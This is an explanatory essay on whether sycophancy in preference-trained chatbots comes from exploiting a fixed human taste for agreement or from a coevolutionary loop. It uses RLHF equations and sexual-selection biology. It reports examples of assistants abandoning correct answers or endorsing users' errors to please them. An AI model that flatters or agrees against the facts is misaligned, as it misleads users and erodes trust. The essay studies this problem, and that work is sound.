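# Sensory exploitation or coevolutionary runaway: two explanations of sycophancy in preference-trained models

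## What are the two explanations of sycophancy?

Sycophancy in an AI chatbot means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the case calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Researchers have repeatedly found it in widely used chatbots. The suspected cause is usually the stage of training in which developers adjust a model towards the responses people prefer. If people prefer to hear that they are right, the model learns to tell them so. The two explanations differ on whether chatbots change that preference. Under sensory exploitation, people's liking for agreement stays as it was. Under coevolutionary runaway, using agreeable chatbots changes it, which in turn changes what the next chatbot learns. Both names come from biology, where they are two of the answers to a long-debated question about why animals' courtship signals suit the tastes of the animals that choose among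 them. The remedy for sycophancy depends on which explanation is right, because correcting for a fixed bias is a different job from correcting for a changing one.

Agreeing with a user is often fine. Suppose a user writes that water boils at a lower temperature high on a mountain, and the chatbot agrees. That agreement is warranted because the claim is true. The user then writes that pasta must therefore cook faster up there. It actually cooks more slowly, because the boiling water is cooler. If the chatbot agrees again, but would have given the right answer to someone who offered no opinion, it is being sycophantic. If it would have given the wrong answer anyway, the error might be plain ignorance.

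Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected real cases of sycophancy from five assistants. In one, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020. When the user replied only that this didn't seem right, GPT-4 apologised and switched to India. In another test, the researchers credited famous poems to the wrong poets, using only poems that the assistants could attribute correctly when asked. The assistants often went along with the mistake, in one case treating John Donne's "Song" as Sylvia Plath's.

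Researchers differ on which agreement counts as sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separate warranted from unwarranted agreement by first labeling the user's claim (valid, invalid, contested and so on) and then grading how far the response goes along with it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, count only agreement with a false belief that the user's message reveals. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a neutral chatbot with one set up to affirm users' views, whether or not those views warranted it. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) reports that two researchers replaced "sycophancy" with "agreeableness bias" between drafts of the same paper. These differences matter because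 a study that only counts agreement cannot distinguish people who enjoy agreement when they are right from people who enjoy it when they are wrong.

The relevant quantity in humans is the taste for agreement, which is how strongly a person favours a response that agrees or praises over an equally good one that does neither.

### How preference training works

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a passage but converses poorly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a Llama model at this stage prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model's output begins with George W. Bush, moves on to the governor of Florida, and ends up at the fact that 2009 was a common year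 starting on a Thursday.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect example questions with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text.

Preference training comes next. It adjusts the model towards responses that people, or a stand-in for people, prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard recipe, which OpenAI used to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the fine-tuning stage and then ranked the model's responses to thousands of prompts. A rater is anyone whose judgement of responses is used in training, whether a paid annotator or a user pressing a thumbs-up button.

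Raters cannot read everything a model produces during training, so developers use the comparisons to train a reward model: a second model that predicts which response people would choose and turns the prediction into a score. A common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices like this:

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the score. If two responses have equal scores, raters are equally likely to pick either one. If A scores one point higher, they pick it about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula fits the raters' actual choices as well as it can. If raters pick the agreeing response a little more often than its quality deserves, the best-fitting scores will include a small bonus for agreement. Because the scores are fitted only to raters' choices, nothing in the formula separates that bonus from a bonus for accuracy.

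In the last step, the chatbot responds to new prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chatbot towards whatever scores well. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts for this step, with no human labels. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty that grows as the chatbot's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. A light penalty lets the algorithm optimise the score harder, which can turn a small bonus for agreement into a strong tendency to agree.

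Developers can also repeat the process. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting new comparisons on the newest model, training a new reward model on them, and optimising again. They also acknowledge that the preferences they used came mostly from their own labelers and researchers. Both points matter for the coevolution explanation, which requires repeated rounds and the right people doing the rating.

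*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. This training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO has the same mathematical objective as RLHF, with the same kind of penalty, so a bias in the comparisons can still affect the chatbot.

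DPO remains in common use. *Jais 2* (2026) describes a family of Arabic-centred models trained with DPO on more than 200,000 preference pairs, and lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among earlier models that used the method. But preference training is now one part of a longer process. Lambert describes a newer stage that rewards the model for answers a program can check, where a rater's liking for agreement has no obvious way to affect the reward.

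### The two causal chains

The exploitation explanation runs in one direction:

> fixed taste for agreement → ratings → sycophantic model

People liked agreement before chatbots existed, so this liking is a pre-existing bias, meaning a preference that the receiver had before the signal that now appeals to it. Raters favour agreement when they compare responses, the reward reflects that preference, and optimisation produces a model that satisfies it, while the preference itself stays the same. Biologists call this sensory exploitation, in which a signal evolves to fit a bias the receiver already has. It may have happened in the beewolf, a wasp whose females hunt honeybees. According to *The Role of Sexual Selection in the Evolution of Chemical Signals*, the male's scent shares a compound with those honeybees.

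Shapira and colleagues analyse a chain like this mathematically. They show that, with the reward held fixed, optimisation increases sycophancy when agreeing responses are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. They trace this overrepresentation to bias among the raters, which, on their account, optimisation can amplify but does not create.

Chatbots could grow more sycophantic even if people's tastes stayed the same, because harder optimisation against the same reward can push a model further in the same direction. Rising sycophancy is therefore poor evidence that people's taste for it is rising too.

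The coevolution explanation keeps the whole of that chain and adds a return arrow:

> taste for agreement → ratings → sycophantic model → stronger taste for agreement → next round of ratings → …

The runaway explanation is roughly that people who spend months with a model that agrees a lot would come to expect agreement, and a response that corrects them would seem colder than it once did. This change in their taste for agreement is the exposure effect. Some of these people are raters, so the next set of comparisons would lean further towards agreement, the next model would agree more, and its users' tastes would shift again.

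How far taste and trait escalate depends on how strongly each affects the other. If each turn of the loop adds sufficiently less than the one before, they raise each other for a while and settle at a finite level, which is bounded coevolution. In runaway, they reinforce each other so strongly that both keep growing until something outside the loop stops them. *Darwin Versus Wallace* explains that in animals, a female preference and a male ornament can become genetically correlated and exaggerate each other until the ornament reduces survival too much. The peacock's tail is the textbook example. Chatbots and their users share no genes, so the link between taste and trait has to form through people's experience and developers' data.

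Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model a loop of this kind. Users pick their favourites among a model's outputs, the developer retrains the model on those picks, and users' preferences drift towards whatever the new model typically produces. Earlier work, they note, had largely assumed fixed preferences. When the developer trains only on picked outputs, an output with a large enough head start takes over completely. Mixing in enough fixed reference data leads to a single stable outcome, whatever the starting point. The model covers generative AI in general, with experiments on images and news text, and doesn't address flattery specifically. It also assumes that users' preferences drift. There is some evidence for this, such as experiments in which biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions, but a change in people's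 opinions on a topic doesn't show that they have come to like being agreed with more.

### Why the return arrow decides

Both explanations begin with a bias, because even runaway needs some initial preference to get started. Even solid evidence that people like agreement therefore cannot distinguish between them.

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people chat with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled, and choose which to go on talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants who had talked with a sycophantic model rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher than the comparison group did. These results are good evidence that people have a taste for agreement, but both explanations predict them. The studies measure how strong the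 taste is at one time, while the explanations disagree about whether it changes. The measured taste may also differ from the original one, since many people who join such a study today have used chatbots before.

Biologists ran into the same difficulty. In *The evolution of preference strength under sensory bias*, Frame and Servedio (2012) separate the origin of a preference from its later evolution, and argue that understanding a present-day preference requires analysing both. A preference can start as a pre-existing bias and later coevolve with the trait it favours. Proving that people's liking for agreement is ancient would therefore not rule out that sycophantic models may also be changing it.

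In a hypothetical test, a user chooses between two equally good responses 100 times and picks the one that agrees with her 60 times. She then spends a year with a sycophantic chatbot and retakes the test. If she still picks the agreeing response 60 times, and other users are like her, the chatbot hasn't changed users' tastes and exploitation is the better description. If she now picks it 70 times because of that year, the first half of the feedback needed for runaway exists. The second half requires her new taste, or that of people like her, to reach the data that trains the next model. That might not happen if the developer relies on contractors whose own tastes haven't changed, or on an AI judge with fixed instructions. Her taste could then drift without affecting the model.

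She might also pick the agreeing response only 45 times. Users may tire of flattery or learn to discount it, and this resistance makes the return arrow negative. Biologists use the term chase-away selection for the contest that follows when receivers grow less responsive to a signal that exploits them. In the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants, if anything, slightly disliked a chatbot made more sycophantic than the baseline, which hints at a limit to how much agreement people want. But the baseline may already have supplied as much agreement as they wanted. The experiment also doesn't show resistance, because a preference between two chatbots can't show that a taste for agreement falls with exposure.

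Much sycophancy may not come from preferences, in which case the two explanations would account for less of it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three open models in *Don't Blame The Preferences* and found that sycophancy was largely in place before preference training began. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point to two other sources: AI judges whose grading instructions reward supportiveness, and user profiles that a deployed chatbot reads before it answers. A chatbot can become sycophantic in any of these ways whether or not its raters prefer agreement, and whether or not that preference is changing.

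## How have biologists told the two apart in animals?

Peahens may have preferred long trains before any peacock had one, or the preference and the trains may have evolved together. To distinguish these histories, biologists have worked out what must be true of the animals' genes in each case. They have then checked by breeding animals and by reconstructing whether the signal or the preference evolved first.

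### Fisher's process

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher set out the runaway explanation in 1915 and 1930. Darwin had argued that female choice produced many male ornaments, but he had no good account of how the females' preferences evolved. Lande and Arnold (1985) credit Fisher with a genetic mechanism that works even in species whose males contribute only sperm to the next generation.

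Suppose some males have longer tails than others, some females prefer long tails, and genes influence both differences. The choosy females mate with long-tailed males. Their sons tend to have long tails and their daughters tend to be choosy, but sons and daughters alike inherit genes from both parents, including genes that only the other sex uses. Genes for long tails and genes for preferring them therefore occur in the same animals more often than they would by chance. When long-tailed sons attract more mates, they spread the preference genes along with the tail genes. More females then prefer long tails, which increases the advantage of having one.

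UC Santa Cruz's *Runaway Sexual Selection* illustrates the first step with a small numerical example. One gene makes females choosy, another gives males an ornament, and each starts in half the population. Choosy females mate only with ornamented males, while the other females have no preference and pick an ornamented male half the time. Ornamented males get three quarters of the matings, so each fathers three times as many offspring as a plain male.

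If each animal has one copy of each gene, and the two genes start out unassociated and pass to offspring independently, then in the next generation 55% of the animals with the ornament gene also have the choosiness gene, compared with 42% of those without. The choosiness gene's share is still 50% in that generation, but it rises to just over 51% in the following one, because ornamented males now carry the gene more often than plain males do and father most of the offspring. Choosy females never had more offspring than the others. Their gene spread because it had become associated with the ornament gene.

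Mark Kirkpatrick analysed a model of this type in 1982, with one gene for the ornament and one for the preference. It shows how the association forms, but the ornament can't keep growing, because a male either has it or doesn't. In Russell Lande's 1981 model, many genes affect each trait, so tails can be any length and preferences any strength, and runaway can occur.

### When does the process run away?

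Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, give Lande's two equations for the change in a single generation:

> change in average ornament = ½ × G × β
>
> change in average preference = ½ × B × β

Here β is the selection gradient on the ornament, which measures how strongly survival and mating success together favour males with more of it. G is the ornament's genetic variance, or how much males differ in it for genetic reasons. B is the genetic covariance between ornament and preference, which measures how far the genes for the two occur together in the same individuals. The ½ appears because the ornament affects only fathers' success. Both lines are cases of the general rule that evolutionary change equals a table of genetic variances and covariances multiplied by the selection gradients.

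The second equation has no term for selection on the preference. In this model a choosy female has as many offspring as any other, so the preference evolves only because B connects it to the ornament.

Fuller, Houle and Travis (2005), in *Sensory Bias as an Explanation for the Evolution of Mate Preferences*, state that runaway requires the covariance between trait and preference (B) to be greater than the variance of the trait (G). As an invented example, suppose the average female prefers tails 10 mm longer than the average male's. Long tails do not reduce survival, and selection moves tail length towards the length females prefer in proportion to the gap. In the first generation, tails grow by 1 mm.

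If B is a fifth of G, the females' favourite length rises by 0.2 mm in the same generation, and the gap shrinks to 9.2 mm. The gap closes once tails have grown by 12.5 mm and the favourite length has risen by 2.5 mm. This is bounded coevolution. If B is instead one and a half times G, the favourite length rises by 1.5 mm while tails grow by only 1 mm, so the gap widens to 10.5 mm. Selection on tails then gets stronger, both lengths rise by more in the next generation, and the gap keeps widening.

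Real tails can reduce survival. In Mead and Arnold's fuller version of the condition, runaway requires the ratio of B to G to exceed a threshold that depends on how strongly selection for survival acts against extreme ornaments and on the form and strength of the preference. They suspect stable outcomes are the most common in nature, because runaway needs more extreme genetic values.

Choosing a mate can also reduce a female's fitness, for instance if it takes time or exposes her to predators. Some early models that included this effect ended with no preference and no exaggerated ornament, and for a while biologists saw that as a serious problem for Fisher's idea. Mead and Arnold report that later models produced runaway even when choosing reduced fitness. Runaway happens easily when neither the preference nor the display reduces fitness. In simulations of this case in *Evolution of female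 multiple mating*, the two rose together until they hit the numerical limit the researchers had set.

### Evidence that preferences follow traits

Gerald Wilkinson and Paul Reillo tested for the genetic link in 1994 with stalk-eyed flies, whose females normally prefer males with widely spaced eyes. For 13 generations, they bred some lines from the males with the widest eye spans for their body size and others from the males with the narrowest, without selecting females for their preferences. In later choice tests, females from the narrow-eyed lines preferred males with narrow eye spans, while those from the wide-eyed and unselected lines preferred wide ones. Selecting for narrow eye spans in males had therefore also changed female preferences, as Fisher's process predicts.

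The experiment is good evidence that B was above zero in these flies. It doesn't show that B was greater than G, so both runaway and bounded coevolution remain possible.

Elsewhere the link is harder to find. *The dilemma of Fisherian sexual selection* (2014) pooled the available studies and concluded that genetic correlations between trait and preference are rare and weak overall, and that Fisher's mechanism may operate only intermittently. A count based on the review by Fowler-Finn and Rodríguez (2016), *The causes of variation in the presence of genetic covariance*, found some covariance in 63% of 43 studies. Roff (2025), in *The evolution of preferred male traits, female preference and the G matrix*, cites that figure but gives a range of only about 0.05 to 0.21 for the size of the correlations.

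Weak correlations are also easy to miss. *Fisher's sons' effect in sexual selection* (2016) argues that most experiments were too small to detect the correlation, and that this almost certainly explains why they so often found none. The fruit fly results in *Genotype-by-Environment Interactions for Female Mate Choice of Male Cuticular Hydrocarbons* fit this explanation, because the correlations between female preference and male attractiveness were consistently positive but none was statistically significant.

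Runaway requires B > G. B divided by G equals the genetic correlation multiplied by the spread of the preference genes' effects relative to the spread of the ornament genes' effects. With a correlation of 0.2, the genetic spread in females' favourite tail length would have to be more than five times the genetic spread in tail length itself. With a correlation of 0.05, it would have to be more than twenty times as large. Correlations this small still allow preferences to shift a little, but they suggest that unlimited runaway is a special case.

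### Exploitation in the same equation

Sensory exploitation fits into the same framework once the preference equation has a second term:

> change in average preference = ½ × (B × selection on the ornament + H × selection on the preference)

H is the genetic variance of the preference. In Fisher's process, the preference changes through the first term. Under exploitation, mate choice exerts no selection on the preference, or a negligible amount. The preference evolves through selection on the same senses for other tasks, such as finding food or spotting predators. In the tail example, females would keep preferring the same length, and tails would grow by 10 mm and then stop.

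So sensory exploitation allows preferences to change, as long as the males' signal doesn't cause the change. Nautilus notes in *The Mate Selection Trapdoor* that the costs and benefits to guppies come from a bias towards orange in general, not just from a preference for oranger males. A female with a strong bias might sometimes choose a worse mate but still benefit overall because she finds more orange fruit. If the fruit disappeared, her descendants might lose their interest in orange males, even though the males didn't cause this.

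### Signals that fit older biases

A male túngara frog calls with a whine and can add one or more short "chucks". Females prefer calls with chucks, especially low-pitched ones. Michael Ryan and colleagues measured the tuning of the females' inner ears in 1990 and found the greatest sensitivity slightly below the pitch of an average chuck, which would explain the preference for low ones. They then measured a related species whose males never chuck and found almost the same tuning. In a later experiment, females of that species preferred recordings of their own males' call with túngara chucks added. The simplest interpretation is that the frogs' common ancestor already had the bias and that túngara males evolved a sound that matched it.

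That interpretation assumes the other species never had chucks. If its ancestors made chucks and later lost them, the females' preference could be left over from that time. Researchers ran into the same problem with swordtails.

Male swordtails have a long, coloured extension of the tail fin, called a sword, which their close relatives, the platyfish, lack. In 1990 Alexandra Basolo attached plastic swords to male platyfish and found that females preferred males with coloured swords to males with transparent ones. The family tree that biologists then used put platyfish near the base of the group and swordtails further up. This implied that the preference came before the sword, and the fish became a textbook case of a pre-existing bias.

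Molecular studies then undermined the tree. In *Comprehensive phylogenetic analysis of all species of swordtails and platies*, Kang, Schartl and colleagues (2013) used DNA from all 26 known species to reconstruct which ancestors had swords. Using maximum likelihood, which finds the history that makes the observed species most probable, they estimated a likelihood of at least 92% that the group's common ancestor had a sword, under every definition of "sword" they tried. A simpler method, which minimises the number of evolutionary changes, often gave no clear result but never supported a swordless ancestor. Platyfish had probably lost their swords, so females could have inherited their preference for swords from ancestors that had them.

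Other evidence still supported a pre-existing bias. Basolo had also tested *Priapella*, a closely related genus in which no species has a sword, and its females preferred sworded males too. If *Priapella* and the swordtails inherited the preference from a shared ancestor, the preference is older than the sword. But *Priapella* may have acquired it separately, and a comparison between two branches can't rule that out.

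Kang and colleagues also report that the preference has changed in some species. Female *Xiphophorus birchmanni* prefer swordless males of their own species to sworded males of another. Swords have also been lost repeatedly. *Recurrent evolution of small body size and loss of the sword ornament* used whole genomes to confirm a further loss, in the small species *X. continens*. In platyfish the preference remained after males lost the sword, and Kang and colleagues suggest that natural selection may have removed it because it attracts predators and makes swimming harder. A preference that began as a bias can therefore last a very long time or reverse.

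In guppies, researchers have compared a mating preference with a possible cause. Trinidadian guppies eat orange fruit that falls into their streams, and Rodd and colleagues (2002) found that both sexes approached and pecked at orange objects more than at objects of other colours, even when no mate was involved. Across populations, the strength of this attraction explained almost all the observed variation in how strongly females preferred males with more orange on them. But this correlation doesn't show which preference influenced the other. A taste for orange fruit could have affected mate choice, or selection through mate choice could have strengthened a general response to orange.

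### Two claims under one name

Fuller, Houle and Travis object that "sensory bias" refers to two claims, and that biologists have often treated evidence for one as evidence for the other. The first is that males evolve traits that stimulate the senses females already have. The second is that natural selection on females' senses in other settings shaped their mating preferences, and that mate choice itself had little or no effect on them.

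The frog and fish experiments mostly support the first claim, which is compatible with Fisher's runaway process. Females whose ears are tuned to a certain pitch will favour males who call at that pitch, and if the genes for the preference and the call then become associated, the preference may start to evolve along with the call. Only the second claim conflicts with runaway, and evidence that a preference is ancient isn't enough to establish it.

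Fuller, Houle and Travis proposed four studies to test the sensory bias model. One involves selecting animals for their behaviour outside mating, such as which colour of food they approach, and checking whether their mating preferences change too. If they don't, natural selection on the senses can't easily explain those preferences. *A Test of the Critical Assumption of the Sensory Bias Model* (Fuller, 2009) reports a simulation of this study that used artificial neural networks instead of animals. Fuller selected networks that preferred red food to yellow or blue food and then tested whether they also preferred red males, a design described in *Testing the assumptions of the sensory bias model*. The effects on mating preferences were small and inconsistent, and the two kinds of preference could evolve separately. This counts against the second claim, though feeding and mating may share fewer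 mechanisms in a simple network than in a fish.

Another proposal is to compare animals that choose their mates with animals that don't, and Roff's experiment on sand crickets comes close to this. In two lines, each female could visit two singing males, and Roff mated her with the one she preferred. In two other lines, Roff paired females with males at random. If mate choice has no effect on preferences, they should not differ between the choosing lines and the random ones.

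By the eleventh generation, females from the random lines responded less than females from the lines with choice to three features of male song: the time a male spent calling, his volume and his chirp rate. Roff measured how steeply a male's share of a female's visits rose with his share of the calling. The slope was 0.134 in the lines with choice and 0.083 in the random lines. For chirp rate, the slopes were 0.352 and 0.157. Mate choice therefore seems to have helped keep these preferences strong, which is hard to reconcile with a preference that is unaffected by its consequences for mating.

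Other results from the experiment fit Fisher's process less well. Random mating should halve the association between unlinked trait and preference genes in each generation, so after several generations the random lines should have had almost none left. But the estimated correlations had not fallen more there than in the lines with choice, although the estimates were very imprecise. Roff suspects that some genes affect both song and preference directly. Females also consistently chose males who called for longer, yet calling time did not increase. Roff's simulations suggest that genetic links to other parts of the song cancelled out the selection, so even a strong preference may fail to change the trait it favours.

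Two quantities would help settle the second claim more generally. One is the genetic correlation between behaviour in mating and behaviour outside it. *A reexamination of theoretical arguments* points out that sensory bias can't make a mating preference respond to selection on, say, foraging unless the two share genes, and that supporters of the hypothesis have often overlooked this requirement. The other is the strength of direct selection on preferences, which is needed to tell which term of the preference equation is larger. Mead and Arnold described it in 2004 as almost completely unexplored.

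### When females resist

Brett Holland and William Rice proposed the idea of chase-away selection in *Chase-Away Sexual Selection* (1998). Like sensory exploitation, it starts with a male display that happens to suit a bias females already have. If the display leads females to mate too often, or with the wrong males, females who respond to it less will leave more offspring, and resistance will spread. Males then need a stronger display to get the same response, which favours still more resistance. *Chase-Away Sexual Selection in Crickets* describes the result as a cycle of antagonistic coevolution.

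Runaway and chase-away selection can both produce males with extravagant ornaments, so a biologist who measured only the males could mistake one for the other. Under runaway, females become more attracted to a given ornament over the generations, whereas under chase-away they become less attracted to it, and the ornament grows because it takes a larger one to attract them.

Rowe and colleagues (2005) consider females whose sensitivity to the signal can evolve. Sensitivity here means how much a stronger signal raises a female's chance of mating. It can fall until females hardly respond, and can even become negative, so that a stronger signal makes them less likely to mate. If resistance itself harms females, for example because fending males off takes energy, both females and the whole population may end up worse off than before the contest began. In some models, signal and resistance rise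 and fall in endless cycles.

To show chase-away, researchers need evidence of both harm and resistance. Mead and Arnold suggest counting offspring. If males' signals push females into mating too often, a female's number of offspring should rise with her first few mates and then decline. Holland and Rice ran a more direct test in 1999 by forcing fruit flies into monogamy with randomly assigned partners for dozens of generations. Since a monogamous male gains nothing by harming his only mate, the conflict should have eased. Males did become less harmful, and females became less resistant to harm. The result supports the idea of an arms race between the sexes, although the experiment concerned physical harm from mating more than attraction to a display.

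### How a bias can start a runaway

Fisher thought that a bias came first. *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations* recounts his supposition that females first attended to conspicuous features for which natural selection had given them "an innate prejudice". Perhaps males with slightly longer tails flew better, so females who liked such tails had healthier sons. Once enough females shared the preference, a long tail would help a male mate whether or not it helped him fly, and Fisher's process could make tails much longer than was useful.

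In the tail example, the initial gap of 10 mm is that prejudice. With the same females at the start, tails grow by 10 mm if the preference doesn't respond and by 12.5 mm if it responds weakly. If it responds strongly enough, tails keep growing until some disadvantage stops them.

*Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations* models females whose choices are flexible and depend on the males around them. When males' traits affect females' preferences socially, the traits and preferences can begin to evolve together while the genetic covariance between them is still zero. These females are the closest animal counterpart to users whose taste for agreement depends on the chatbots they have used.

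## What do the two explanations say when written as equations?

Like the equations for animals, the equations for chatbots track a trait and a preference for it, but they don't involve genes. Exploitation needs only an equation for the trait, because the preference stays fixed, while coevolution needs a second equation for the preference. Working through both gives two results that are easy to miss in a verbal account. A model can become almost completely sycophantic while people's preferences do not change, and chatbots can change people's preferences without causing a runaway.

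### One round of training with fixed tastes

Shapira and colleagues consider a prompt that reveals a false belief, such as the belief that pasta cooks faster on a mountain. Before preference training, the model (the "base model") would agree in some of its responses and correct the user in the others. Each response has a reward. Training looks for the probabilities that give the highest average reward, minus the penalty for moving away from the base model. The exact solution is

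> new probability of a response = base probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

β is the optimisation pressure, which is high when the penalty is light. Z is a normaliser. It equals the average of e^(β × reward) over the base model's responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution.

Let A equal 1 for a response that agrees and 0 for one that corrects, so that the average of A is the model's rate of agreement. According to the formula, the new rate is the base model's average of A × e^(β × reward), divided by Z. Subtracting the old rate leaves the average of a product minus the product of two averages, all divided by Z. That difference is the definition of a covariance, which gives the theorem:

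> change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the base model's responses, and it is positive when agreeing responses tend to have the larger exponential weights. Training on a given reward therefore increases agreement with the false belief exactly when that is true. Since every response here either agrees or corrects, the theorem also has a more concrete form:

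> change in agreement = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the base model's rate of agreement, m₁ is the average exponential weight of its agreeing responses, and m₀ is the average weight of its correcting ones. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base model agrees half the time and falls to zero when it always agrees or always corrects. If the base model reliably corrects a particular mistake, there is very little agreement for training to amplify.

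When the pressure is low, e^(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and Z is close to 1. The constant 1 adds nothing to a covariance, so what remains is

> change in agreement ≈ β × Cov(A, reward) = β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

This is the mean-gap condition: light optimisation increases agreement if agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones.

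Under heavy optimisation, average scores can be misleading because the exponential gives far more weight to the highest scores. Suppose every correcting response scores 1, while of every hundred agreeing responses, 99 score 0 and one is charming enough to score 6. Agreeing responses then average only 0.06, and light training at β = 0.1 makes the model correct people more often. At β = 1, the charming response has a weight of about 403, which raises the average weight of agreeing responses to about 5.0, compared with 2.7 for correcting ones, so training makes the model agree more. A developer who tested only the lightly trained model would wrongly expect heavier training to make the model correct people more often.

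Shapira and colleagues find the same pattern when developers leave the model unchanged and use the reward to choose among its responses. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The change in agreement is N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the base model's responses that score no higher than a given response. Raising N has much the same effect as raising β, since both favour whatever is most common among the highest-scoring responses.

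### From taste to reward

In these equations the taste for agreement acts through the reward. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response over an equally good correcting one 60% of the time. The odds are then 1.5 to 1, and their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is about 0.405. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the Bradley–Terry formula can fit the raters' choices exactly, the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average of these log-odds over all such pairs. If the formula fits imperfectly, agreeing responses still have the higher average reward as long as the raters' bias is large enough compared with the error.

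A fixed taste therefore produces a fixed reward gap, but its effect on the model depends on the pressure. Suppose, for simplicity, that every agreeing response scores 0.405 more than every correcting one. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power of β. If the base model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, the trained model agrees 39% of the time at β = 1, 76% at β = 5 and 96% at β = 10. Raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in all three cases, so the increase is pure exploitation of a mild, unchanging taste.

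Because the gap is an average of log-odds, a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones, so the gap may not match what raters prefer in most cases. For example, raters might pick the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. The average log-odds are then about −0.09, so correction gets a slightly higher reward on average even though raters prefer agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

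A gap in favour of agreement also doesn't prove that raters enjoy agreement. A rater who believes that pasta cooks faster on a mountain may prefer the response that confirms it because it looks correct. Shapira and colleagues call this self-agreement. They conjecture that training produces more sycophantic models when the people who write the prompts also rate the responses, since the rater then always shares the user's mistake. The source of the bias makes no difference to the equations, but it matters for the coevolution explanation, because a chatbot that spreads a false belief would increase self-agreement without making anyone fonder of flattery.

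Everything so far takes raters' preferences as given. The theorems show how training turns a bias into behaviour, but they contain no term for how that behaviour later affects the raters.

### Repeated rounds with moving tastes

Wei and colleagues add that term. In each round of their loop, users pick from a batch of the model's outputs, and then both the model and users' taste change:

> next model = (1 − η) × reference data + η × users' picks from the current model
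>
> next taste = (1 − s) × current taste + s × next model's average output

η is the share of users' picks in the training data, and the rest is fixed reference data. The second equation is the return arrow, and s is how far taste moves in one round, from just above 0 (hardly at all) to 1 (all the way). Taste is a list of numbers, one for each feature of the outputs, and an output's reward is how closely its features match that list.

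The picking step closely resembles preference training. If users choose from a very large batch, their picks multiply each output's probability by an exponential of its reward and then rescale the probabilities to sum to one, which is the formula from the one-sided theorem. So the first equation describes repeated rounds of exploitation, optionally diluted, and only the second equation adds coevolution.

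Suppose the developer uses no reference data, so that η = 1. The model then stops changing only if all the outputs it still produces are equally rewarding. If some were better than the rest, users would pick them more often and the next model would produce more of them. Any one output can therefore be an end point, where the model produces only that output and users' taste matches it exactly. Wei and colleagues prove that the model reaches this end point if the output has a sufficient head start and users' taste is already close to it. The combined share of all other outputs shrinks by at least a constant factor each round.

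That theorem requires a large head start, with the output already making up more than three quarters of what the model produces. In the experiments, outputs took over from a much smaller share. An image model started out making ten kinds of picture in roughly equal numbers, and the simulated users initially liked only aeroplanes. After 20 rounds of retraining on their picks, more than 95% of its pictures were of aeroplanes. When the simulated users initially liked cats, the model shifted to cats instead.

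For sycophancy, the two kinds of output are "agreeing" and "correcting", and the same equations can lead to either. If users start with a strong preference for correction and the model mostly corrects them, the loop locks in correction. Because the loop strengthens whichever output is ahead, a coevolutionary account of sycophancy still has to explain why agreement starts ahead.

Reference data changes the outcome. If there is enough of it, Wei and colleagues prove that model and taste settle at a single equilibrium wherever they began. The condition is

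> η × (Lₚ + 2L_w) < 1

Lₚ limits how much a retraining step can magnify a difference between two models, and L_w does the same for a difference between two tastes. If tastes were fixed, η × Lₚ < 1 would be enough. The extra 2L_w is needed because tastes can also change, so the reference data has to restrain both the model and the tastes.

The condition is far too strict to be a practical guide. Even if users are at most about seven times as likely to pick the best output as the worst, the condition requires more than 99.7% of the training data to be reference data, or more than 99.3% if users' tastes are fixed. These are worst-case figures. In the image experiment, where users' choices depended much more strongly on their tastes, 90% reference data was enough to keep the ten kinds of picture close to equal for 20 rounds, whether users started out liking aeroplanes or cats. With 50% reference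 data, aeroplanes levelled off at about half of the output.

### Does lock-in require tastes to change?

Changes in users' taste did little to cause the aeroplane takeover, even though it resembles a runaway. The simulated users began with a taste that was entirely for aeroplanes, so it could not get any stronger. It also moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round. When Wei and colleagues raised that figure to 30%, the takeover became slower. The early models still made all ten kinds of picture, so users' taste drifted towards an even mix and they picked aeroplanes less consistently. Users' taste swung back only as aeroplanes became common.

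Wei and colleagues also solve the case in which users' taste never changes, and find that as the reference data shrinks towards nothing, the model concentrates on whatever users like best. Repeated exploitation can therefore produce this concentration without any change in taste.

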